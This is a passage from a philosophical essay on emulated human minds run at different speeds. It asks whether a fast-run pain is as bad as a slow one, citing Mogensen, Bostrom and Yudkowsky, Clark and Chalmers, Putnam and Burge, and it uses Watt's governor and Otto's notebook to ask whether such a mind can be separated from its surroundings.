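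For copies that last a few hours, Hanson thinks the choice would feel less like "Should I die?" than "Do I want to remember this?" Reason's reviewer doubts that such copies would accept their end without resisting. Nineteen years would be much harder to give up than an afternoon, and the woman who had lived them might reasonably refuse.

What she would lose also depends on who had lived those years with her. If she had spent them alone at k = 1,000, a copy saved after last Sunday's lunch would suit Tom well, since she would remember the conversation as clearly as he did. If she had spent them in a fast city and married there, she would know nothing of the marriage her husband remembered.

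## The same pain computed at two speeds

Until now, this report has counted a subjective year as a full year of the woman's life, even when it took less than nine hours by the clock. That is easier to question when the experience is short and unpleasant. Suppose she burns her hand on a virtual stove, and it hurts for a subjective minute. An operator runs that minute twice from the same saved copy, once at k = 1 and once at k = 60, with the virtual kitchen running at her speed each time. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, both runs take 600,000 steps. The run takes a minute by the clock at k = 1 and a second at k = 60.

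As in Hutter's sealed world, she says and does the same things at either speed, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether the fast burn felt different. Even if the two burns felt the same, people could still disagree about which was worse for her.

### Why the burns should feel the same

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes computational functionalism as the popular view that computational organisation determines consciousness. On this view, the burns feel the same because they are the same computation. The Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, has a series of configurations and rules for getting from one to the next. The model doesn't specify how long the machine spends in each configuration, so a sum has the same answer whether it takes a second or a week.

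A weaker assumption leads to a similar conclusion. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the EA Forum, assumes only that experiences go along with the brain functions that normally accompany them. Suppose instead that her feelings kept to clock time while her brain sped up. If she normally feels a burn half a second after touching the stove, then at k = 60 she would feel it 30 subjective seconds after the touch. By then she would be standing at the tap, complaining about a pain she had not yet felt. *The Subject in Subjective Time* compares this delay to jet lag and finds it absurd. The argument doesn't need a computer, since we can imagine a warlock casting a spell that slows every process in a living body.

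This is a good argument against feelings that lag behind the brain, but it doesn't rule out a fast brain that feels nothing, because some process essential to experience might be unable to speed up. According to the thesis, such a process is hard to picture unless one invents it to block the argument, though in some theories consciousness does depend on the physical details of the machine.

### Theories that depend on physical time or physical causes

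Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to digital consciousness, one of which is that physical time constrains experience. On a hypothetical theory of this kind, people feel a pain only if the brain activity behind it lasts at least 100 milliseconds of clock time. If the activity behind a pang from the burn lasts 300 milliseconds at k = 1, it lasts five at k = 60, so she would shout without feeling the pang. She would stop feeling it as soon as k passed 3. This would be an intrinsic effect of speed that her behaviour could never reveal.

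Evidence from people can hardly support such a theory over its rivals. In a living brain, 100 milliseconds by the clock is also 100 milliseconds of the brain's processing. If people fail to notice anything shorter, the limit could equally be a minimum number of processing steps, which would take less time in a faster mind.

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's physical causal structure, roughly how far the whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. This can be measured over many timescales, but the theory counts only the one with the highest value, perhaps around a tenth of a second in a human brain.

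According to the theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine, whatever program it is running. In an ordinary computer each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so the theory's supporters conclude that such a machine has almost no consciousness, even if it emulates a brain perfectly. They would therefore expect neither burn to hurt. Theories that place consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field probably imply the same, because a computer's field depends on the currents in its chips and need not resemble the field of the brain it emulates.

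The prediction is different for hardware whose circuits affect each other as neurons do, such as a vastly larger version of the BrainScaleS chips. If every circuit ran 60 times faster, the measure would peak at a timescale of under two milliseconds instead of a tenth of a second, but each state would constrain the next exactly as before. The causal structure would be the same, so the theory should predict the same pain at either speed.

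### Whether the burns feel equally long

It is not obvious what it means to feel a length of time. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen distinguishes how long people judge an experience to be from how long it feels. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. In studies he cites, people's sense of whether time was dragging was unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. So the woman's identical estimates after both burns show only that she judges them to be equally long.

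She would not notice time dragging at k = 60 either. Mogensen expects time to seem neither fast nor slow to any mind that perceives its world in the normal way. He therefore looks for what changes in people when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level might differ between minds.

The speed of thought may affect how long events seem to last. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think that people's thoughts speed up in such emergencies, so outside events seem slow by comparison. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (2013), Phillips argues that we perceive durations relative to our ongoing thoughts and other mental activity. Arstila thinks people notice their own mental speed less directly, from how quickly they can shift their attention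 or react.

An experiment on free fall fits this account. Volunteers were dropped from a platform while watching a display that flickered slightly too fast to read. They could read it no better than usual, as one would expect if thought speeds up but vision does not. They also judged that their own falls had lasted longer than other people's. The researchers concluded instead that time had not slowed for the volunteers during the fall, and that the fall only seemed longer in memory.

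If Arstila and Phillips are right, the two burns feel equally long, because she has the same thoughts between the same events in the kitchen. If she alone sped up, the kitchen would seem to slow down, so on their account the feeling that time has slowed depends on her speed relative to her surroundings.

A second candidate develops von Baer's idea that the mind measures time by its own impressions. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme suggests that experience comes in separate frames, each of which feels like one unit of time. People sometimes see a turning wheel spin backwards in steady light, as it does in films, which suggests that vision works in frames. Another experiment suggests that the brain updates what we see about every 450 milliseconds. If so, a subjective minute contains about 133 frames, and the fast burn fits the same number into one second, at 7.5 milliseconds each. The evidence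 for frames is disputed, and at least one reviewer found it unpersuasive.

In *Subjective Duration* (2013), Geoffrey Lee doubts that a long experience has a felt length of its own. He thinks each brief experience presents a short stretch of events all at once, and that a minute of pain is a series of these, which seems to have lasted a certain time only when the person looks back on it. The woman has the same memories after both burns, so the burns also seem equally long to her in retrospect.

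These accounts disagree about what felt duration is, but on all of them the burns have the same felt duration. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that an emulated life feels exactly the same from the inside at any speed, but he disagrees about how much this matters.

### When an experience must itself change

Some philosophers hold that experiencing change requires the experience itself to change. On this view, you can feel a throb grow stronger only if your feeling grows stronger too. The general principle is that an experience must itself have any temporal property it represents.

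If each throb of the burn takes four subjective seconds, the feeling lasts about a fifteenth of a clock second at k = 60. If only an experience lasting four clock seconds can represent a four-second throb, she would feel a rapid flutter and sincerely describe it as a slow throb.

Phillips, who defends the principle, can also avoid this problem. In a draft of his paper, he denies that we perceive any duration in absolute units, and compares perceiving duration to seeing a stick only as longer or shorter than other things. If the kitchen timer gives a one-second beep, each throb lasts four times as long as the beep in both runs. A uniform speedup preserves the order and relative durations of events, so an experience that mirrors only these can stay the same.

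Lee rejects the principle, so he doesn't face the difficulty. He thinks the brain gathers the stages of a change into a single representation, much as a written melody shows all its notes at once. The woman's brain would build the same representations at either speed.

### Which burn is worse

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that when the duration of an experience is of basic moral importance, its subjective duration is what counts. They distinguish subjective duration from how long the experience seems. A stimulant, for example, can make an hour seem longer while the brain's basic computations run at about their usual speed.

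They state the principle without arguing for it, but show where it would matter. A court that sentences an emulation to four years in prison has to say whether it means clock years or subjective years. At k = 1,000, four clock years are 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years pass in about a day and a half of clock time. They also ask whether a fast mind in pain should get help before a human. Suppose, for illustration, that a burn rates five units of badness per second.

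| | Clock time | Subjective time | Badness by clock time | Badness by subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow burn, k = 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 300 | 300 |
| Fast burn, k = 60 | 1 second | 1 minute | 5 | 300 |
| A longer burn at k = 60 | 1 minute | 1 hour | 300 | 18,000 |

If a nurse can help either Tom or the woman first, and both have burns that will hurt for another minute of clock time, the principle gives the woman much higher priority. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have used the same intuition to argue that digital minds could one day have most of the wellbeing in the world. If only clock time counts, running faster does not add to these minds' total wellbeing.

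Mogensen argues that clock time can still measure how long a pain lasts under special relativity if the clock travels with the sufferer. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about the pain's duration, but they all agree on what that clock reads. By this measure, the twin on the starship ages six years, which matches her own experience. The fast burn still lasts one second by a clock beside the emulation's computer.

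Lee thinks most people would side with subjective time on reflection. Given a choice between an hour of pain at normal speed and an equally intense hour with their whole brain running at k = 2, most people would choose the hour at normal speed. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) offers a short argument for the same view. If two experiences feel exactly the same, they are equally good or bad in themselves, so a ten-minute pain is no worse than a five-minute one that feels exactly the same.

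### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen accepts that these intuitions are strong, but he thinks they weaken once we specify what felt duration is. If it is the speed of thought relative to outside events, he sees no reason why that alone should make a pain worse. Someone whose mind races may have more time to dread what comes next, and dread can make a pain worse, but he counts that as a change in intensity, and his question is about duration.

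He argues that counting frames works little better. A mind with continuous experience might have no frames to count, yet eight hours of pain would surely be worse for it than one second. Frames might still matter indirectly. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A mind that feels each change suffers an average badness of 34, while one that blurs them into a steady 5 suffers 25. But this gives no reason to think a steady pain is worse for a mind with more frames. It also gives no reason to think either of the two burns is worse than the other, because the woman feels the same changes in both.

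Mogensen also considers the possibility that there are gaps between frames in which we feel nothing. A mind with more frames per second could then spend less time in the gaps and more in pain. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With frames and gaps of equal length, even a million-fold speedup could only double it. He adds that this explanation really measures pain by clock time. In the woman's case, the share of time spent in pain wouldn't change, because a uniform speedup shortens frames and gaps alike. The slow burn would contain 30 clock seconds of pain and the fast one half a second.

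He then describes the thought experiment behind most people's intuition. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later run her whole life on computers, in less than an hour on some and over decades on others. Many people find it natural to think that these lives are all equally good as far as her experiences go.

One argument for measuring pain by subjective time is that nobody could tell the two lives apart from the inside. Mogensen replies that we must first decide which moments to compare. If we pair moments by clock time, the two burns differ. Half a second in, the slow woman has only just felt the pain, while the fast one is already at the tap. If we pair them by subjective time, they match, but then we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

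Mogensen gives a counterexample to the alternative view that two experiences are equally bad if there is any way to pair their moments so that they match. In it, a mind feels a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. If the pain lasts one second in one case and two in another, we can pair each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one. The mind couldn't notice any difference between the paired moments, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

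This works against pairing moments in general, but the two burns can still be paired step by step, because each has 600,000 steps. If his forgetful mind were an emulation at k = 1, it would go through 10,000 steps in one second and 20,000 in two, so the steps couldn't be paired one to one. A defender of subjective time could therefore require the steps to match, but would then have to explain why steps are what counts.

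The natural explanation is that a mind is a computation and a computation has no duration. Brian Tomasik argues in *Sentience and clock speed* (2011) that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. Mogensen objects that time may matter to the mind even if the model leaves it out. Turing machines leave out time, and critics have long cited this as a reason to doubt that they fully describe thinking. Defenders usually answer that we can add the timings as a separate assumption. Either way, experience happens in time, so a model without time is incomplete.

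Mogensen is right that the Turing machine alone doesn't settle the matter. But adding the timings back shows only that one burn lasted 60 times as long as the other, which is no reason to think it was worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2023) says he offers no positive argument for clock time, though he finds it more plausible than it may first appear. He also thinks it possible that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

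### Replies to Mogensen

The bioethics thesis accepts that subjective time is the speed of thought but argues that Mogensen dismisses it too quickly. When people imagine faster thought, they picture racing ideas rather than a speedup of the whole mind, including whatever part does the perceiving. If that part speeds up too, the world seems to slow down, and it is much less obvious that the change is irrelevant to how much someone suffers.

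It also suggests adding up wellbeing over the person who has it. With E for how good or bad an experience is at each moment, the clock-time total is

∫ E(t) dt.

The alternative is

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt,

where T′ is the rate at which the subject's own mental life goes by. If T′ is 60 for the fast burn and E is five units of badness, the total is 5 × 60 × 1 = 300, the same as for the slow one.

Why should T′ follow her thoughts? Mogensen suggested to the thesis's author that we might as well identify people with their feelings, in which case the speed of their thoughts wouldn't matter. The author finds this credible, and answers with a comparison. Suppose the burn makes her brain process 1,000 molecules of a stress hormone, whether it runs fast or slow. If we counted the molecules being processed at each instant and added up the counts over clock time, the slow brain would appear to have used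 60 times as much hormone. Nobody measures hormones that way, so perhaps we shouldn't measure pain that way either.

But pain might be more like light from a lamp. A lamp that shines for a minute gives out 60 times as much light as an equally bright one that shines for a second. The comparison with hormones helps only if an experience is a fixed amount of something that the brain can get through quickly or slowly, like a batch of molecules, and Mogensen could deny that.

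The thesis also appeals to a game in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives out a man's whole life in a few minutes. Suppose you took off a headset and learned that your life so far had been such a game. It is hard to believe that decades of love and grief counted for no more than a few minutes of mild amusement. But you would feel the same afterward if the machine had only planted the memories. Lee has a related difficulty. If a pain has a felt length only in memory, a drug that shortened the memory should make the pain less bad, which he admits seems wrong.

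A digital computer can slow down by waiting between steps, which creates a problem for measuring pain by clock time. At k = 60, the machine finishes a step in about 1.7 microseconds. To run the same burn at k = 1, the operator could leave the chips as they are and add a wait of 98.3 microseconds after each step. The slow burn would then consist of one second of computing and 59 seconds of waiting. If she feels nothing while the machine waits, both burns contain one second of pain by the clock, so the slow one is no worse by that measure.

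Mogensen mentions that consciousness might hold its content between updates, as a screen holds a picture, so the pain might continue during the waits. But then an operator who paused her for an hour in the middle of the burn would put her through another hour of pain that she could never notice or remember, which is hard to accept. The operator could avoid the waits by using slower chips that compute throughout the minute, and on those the slow burn might contain 60 times as much pain by the clock. It would be strange, though, if the badness of a burn depended on how the engineers slowed the machine down.

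## Whether a mind can be separated from its surroundings: Watt's governor, Otto's notebook and Twin Earth

Both burns happened in a kitchen that ran at the woman's own speed. If the kitchen had stayed at k = 1, most people would say that her mind was the same and only its relation to the kitchen had changed. This assumes that a mind can be separated from its relation to the world, which some philosophers deny. If they are right, a mismatch in speed could itself change her mind, even before it made her lonely or irritable.

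### Watt's governor

In the late 1780s James Watt began fitting steam engines with a governor to keep them at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a spindle, and two arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball on its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they sink and open the valve again.

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how minds work. A computer could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the right speed, and calculating how far to turn the valve. The governor doesn't work in steps like these. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, so predicting what the arms will do requires knowing what the engine is doing at the same moment. Van Gelder thought that much of human thinking is like this, and that the system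 responsible for it can include things outside the body, such as the way a door grows in somebody's view as they walk towards it.

A governor that runs too fast for its engine fails much as a fast mind with ordinary senses does. The arms settle at an angle θ from the spindle when

ω² = g / (l cos θ),

where ω is the spindle's speed of rotation, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at 45 degrees when the spindle turns about 65 times a minute. A pendulum a quarter as long swings twice as fast, so an engineer could run the governor at k = 2 by cutting the arms to 7.5 centimetres. But the shorter arms don't reach 45 degrees until the spindle turns 130 times a minute, so the valve stays too far open and the engine runs at about twice its proper speed. At k = 10 the arms would be three millimetres long and the engine would have to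 reach 650 turns a minute, which might wreck it.

The engineer can fix this with a gear that turns the spindle k times as fast, which gives the fast governor a fast input. Suppose the governor now runs at k times its normal speed and the engine at m times its own, with the gear set to suit them. Let φ be how far the arms are from their usual angle, and v how far the engine is from its proper speed. For small disturbances,

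φ″ + krφ′ + k²aφ = k²bv, and v′ = −mcφ.

Here φ′ and φ″ are the arms' velocity and acceleration, r is friction, a is the pull back towards the usual angle, b is how strongly extra engine speed lifts the arms, and c is how strongly closing the valve slows the engine. The engine returns to its proper speed only if

k/m > bc/(ra).

So once the gear is right, whether the engine settles depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. If the right-hand side is 0.5, a governor slowed to k = 0.4 makes the engine's speed swing up and down more and more violently, while one at k = 10 keeps it steady. If the engine also speeds up tenfold, the ratio returns to 1.

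If van Gelder is right, speeding up only the woman changes the systems in which some of her thinking happens. She and Tom no longer make up a system that can hold a conversation, and she and a falling cup no longer make up a system that can produce a catch. Shared speedup restores conversation with anyone who speeds up with her. Uniform speedup, in which everything speeds up equally, also restores the catch.

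But even in this closely coupled system, the engineer can describe the governor separately. Its own properties are r, a, b and k, and none of them depends on m. An engineer who finds the governor on the wrong engine can say that nothing is wrong with the governor itself, and we could say the same of the woman.

### Whether timing is part of a thought

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Scott Kelso changed how people moved by speeding up a metronome while the people themselves ran at normal speed. He asked them to wag both index fingers in time with the beat. At low speeds they could move their fingers either in step or in opposition, but above a certain rate one pattern took over. Speeding up the person as well should remove the effect. If the switch comes at two beats a second for somebody at k = 1, it should come at twenty a second for the same person at k = 10 with a body sped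 up to match, which is still two beats per second of their own time.

*The Place of Time in Cognition*, by Daniel Weiskopf, discusses that experiment and rejects van Gelder's larger argument. Weiskopf agrees that timing matters to an organism's success, since a listener has to make sense of one sentence before the next arrives, but it doesn't follow that a thought's timing is part of what makes it that thought. Van Gelder and his colleague Robert Port themselves allow that some thinking, such as doing long division in your head, may happen in separate steps, which could presumably run at any speed.

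Weiskopf also points out that one of van Gelder's favourite models doesn't fix how fast a person deliberates. In Decision Field Theory, a person choosing between two options considers one pair of consequences after another until a preference is strong enough. A number called h sets how long each comparison takes, and the model's designers chose it to fit the data. If we divide h by 1,000, the model describes the woman at k = 1,000, who wavers in the same way and makes the same choice in a thousandth of the time.

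The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a compromise in his 1998 article "Time and Mind". Rhythms in the brain might work as symbols, so that timing partly determines what a brain state represents. Suppose 40 pulses a second stand for red and 50 for green. At k = 1,000 the signal for red has 40,000 pulses per clock second, but the neurons that receive it are also a thousand times faster, so they still get 40 per subjective second. She would see the wrong colours only if part of her brain kept its old speed. Weiskopf thinks van Gelder's side would reject the compromise because it treats timing as part of how the brain carries a thought, not as part of the thought itself.

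There is an older reason to think she keeps the same mind. As Shores (2011) explains in *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam held that two systems share a mind if the same sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of behaviour in both, whatever they are made of. When the woman runs fast alone, she behaves differently, but she also receives different inputs, and she would still respond to any given sequence of inputs in the same way.

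### Too slow to count as a mind

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) makes speed a condition of having a mind. He imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and built from beer cans and string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and he is willing to call only that one a mind. The speed a mind needs depends on how fast the events that matter around it happen. If everything that mattered in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing, but if it returned to our universe it would be "worse than moronic".

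On this view the woman loses nothing by running at k = 1,000, because she has her answer early and can wait to give it. The danger is in running too slowly. Suppose everything around Tom sped up a millionfold and he didn't. His ten-second answers would take 116 days by other people's clocks, and he could never get out of the way of a car. By Dennett's test he would have stopped being a mind, although nothing in his head had changed and he was still thinking. It seems better to say that he would still have a mind but be helpless.

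Dennett's own essay is compatible with this. He calls "mind" an honorific here, and says that if computers turned out too slow to cope with our world, AI researchers could still have discovered what a mind essentially is. So his argument is good evidence that practical intelligence depends on relative speed, but it doesn't show that Tom's thoughts do.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that part of a person's mind can be outside their body. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she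 recalled the address, he believed it before he looked it up.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every book a person owns as part of that person's mind. They do count Otto's notebook, which he always has with him. He finds things in it easily, trusts it without question, and once consciously accepted what he wrote there.

How easily Otto can consult his notebook depends on how fast his mind runs. Suppose an operator emulates Otto and has a robot arm hold his old notebook up to a camera. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a lookup that takes two seconds of clock time lasts 33 subjective minutes. If he needs thirty facts in a subjective day, he spends almost 17 hours waiting for them. The notebook would hardly qualify as his memory any longer, so on this theory the operator has removed beliefs from Otto's mind just by speeding him up. Inga, running at the same speed, would still remember the address at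 once.

Clark and Chalmers also discuss players of *Tetris*, who have to fit falling blocks together. Rotating a block 90 degrees in the head takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, 0.2 to choose the button and 0.1 for the block to turn. If only the player speeds up, the 0.1 seconds becomes longer relative to the player's thinking, but the other two times don't.

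| Subjective time needed | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto looks up an address | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Turning a block with the button | 0.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 1 min 40 s |
| Turning a block in the head | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |

Above k = 8, the player does better without the button. If tools like this are part of a mind, a mind that sped up alone would gradually lose them, until only the part in its head remained.

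On Clark and Chalmers's theory, speeding up only Otto's brain is an uneven speedup of a single mind, like running some of his neurons at k = 1,000 and leaving the rest at k = 1. Uniform speedup restores his memory because it speeds up the notebook too. Shared speedup doesn't restore it if the notebook stays in the physical world, though a friend sped up with him could tell him the address. The operator could instead copy the notebook into the simulation, which would give Otto his beliefs back without speeding up anybody else.

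The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse what affects a mind with what makes it up. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but nobody concludes that the bending also takes place in the room. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook helps him remember without being part of his memory, and at k = 1,000 he has lost only a useful tool. This seems right about most tools. It is harder to apply to someone who depends on his notebook as much as Otto does, because the notebook differs from Inga's memory mainly in where it is. Brie Gertler avoids the problem by denying that stored beliefs belong to the mind at all, even when they are in the brain. If she is right, neither Otto nor Inga loses any part of their mind by running fast, but most of what we ordinarily say people know isn't in their minds.

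### Twin Earth

Putnam also argued that what a person's words mean depends partly on the person's surroundings. In 1975 he imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before chemists could have told the two liquids apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might both say "water is wet" with their brains in the same state. The man on Earth would be talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ.

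Tyler Burge made a similar argument about how other people use words. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for diseases of the joints, so he has a false belief about arthritis. If he had lived the same life in a community where the word also covered pains in the thigh, he would have had a true belief about something else.

Clark and Chalmers distinguish their theory from these arguments because Otto's notebook matters for what it does for him now, whereas the meaning of "water" depends on a history. So if an operator raises the woman's speed this afternoon, her words will still mean the same things this evening. Their meanings could change over a long life in a simulated world, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Putnam claimed in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat and fed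 a virtual world could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats.

The woman starts out better connected than that, because she dealt with real water for thirty years before the scan. If, crudely, a word refers to whatever its user has mostly applied it to, "water" would begin to mean the virtual kind after thirty subjective years of virtual taps. The change comes from where she has lived and for how many subjective years, not from her speed, which only determines whether those years take thirty clock years (k = 1) or 11 clock days (k = 1,000).

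Two subjective centuries at k = 1,000 take 73 clock days. Suppose that by then she calls any lasting ache arthritis, including one in her thigh. If she still means whatever Tom's doctors mean by the word, she is wrong, as Burge's patient was. But if she no longer cares what they mean, the word has a new meaning when she uses it, and she is right. Her brain could be in much the same state in both cases.

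Fast companions would give her a community against whose usage hers could be right or wrong, but they wouldn't restore the old meaning, because their usage would drift too while Tom's doctors aged ten weeks. To keep her usage matched to that of everyone she used to talk to, an operator would have to speed up all of them, and even then their language would change as much as languages do in two hundred years.

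Words for time can raise a problem even in Hutter's sealed world. Suppose that at k = 60 the woman says that a virtual kettle took a minute to boil. If she means sixty ticks of the kitchen clock, she is right at any speed. But she may still mean sixty seconds as physicists outside define them, by the radiation of caesium atoms, and by that definition the kettle took one second. Her statement would then be true at k = 1 and false at k = 60, although everything in her world had sped up together. The difference arises because the speedup didn't include the atoms outside that her word still depended on, so it isn't an intrinsic effect of speed.

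### Narrow content

Many philosophers reply to Putnam and Burge that thoughts also have a narrow content, which a person shares with their double on Twin Earth. Jerry Fodor treated it as a function that takes a thinker's surroundings as input and returns what the thought is about. For "water is wet" it returns H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and it might return virtual water in a simulated kitchen. Moving the woman between these places changes the function's input but not the function, so her mind in this narrow sense stays the same. But it is hard to say what a narrow content is, because any word we use to describe it already refers to something in our own surroundings.

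A simpler reason not to worry about a change of reference is that what the woman's words refer to is not an input to the equation for an emulation. Two copies in the same state, given the same input, will do the same thing even if one is thinking about water and the other about virtual water. In *Semantic externalism and the mechanics of thought* (2009), summarised on PhilArchive, Carrie Figdor disputes the common argument that what a thought is about can't affect what a computational mind does. Even if she is right, a difference in reference alone could not make one copy irritable and leave the other calm.

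### What is left of the distinction

These arguments would also apply to many people whose brains run at normal speed. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, a widower whose wife remembered every family birthday for him has lost part of his own memory. A woman who moves from London to New York will eventually mean something else by "football", if Burge is right. Such people sometimes say they have become somebody else, and there may be some truth in that, but nobody would take it as evidence about how fast they think. When the sped-up woman loses touch with Tom because of her speed, she changes in the same way as the widower.

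Her mind would still need some surroundings, though. Linssen and Lemmens argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (2016) that an emulation will always need a body, because the parts of the brain that plan and judge are closely connected to those that sense and move. They also cite the theory that people build abstract ideas on physical ones, as when they speak of prices going up because they have watched water rise in a cup. An emulation without a body might therefore lose some of her ability to think as well as to act.

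But a simulated body would do, and people seem to adapt quickly to unfamiliar ones. When an experimenter holds a robot over a drop, the skin of the person steering it and looking through its camera reacts as if that person were in danger. Long delays spoil this feeling of being where the robot is. So the woman needs a body that runs at about her own speed, but not necessarily the body and neighbours she started with.

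The test for an intrinsic effect doesn't depend on where her mind ends, because uniform speedup includes her brain, her body, her notebook and the people she talks to.

These philosophers cast doubt on the claim that speeding up a mind without its surroundings changes only the mind's relation to the world. Otto's beliefs go missing when he runs faster than his notebook and return as soon as the notebook runs at his speed, so their loss is a relational effect. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the loss is also a change in his mind.
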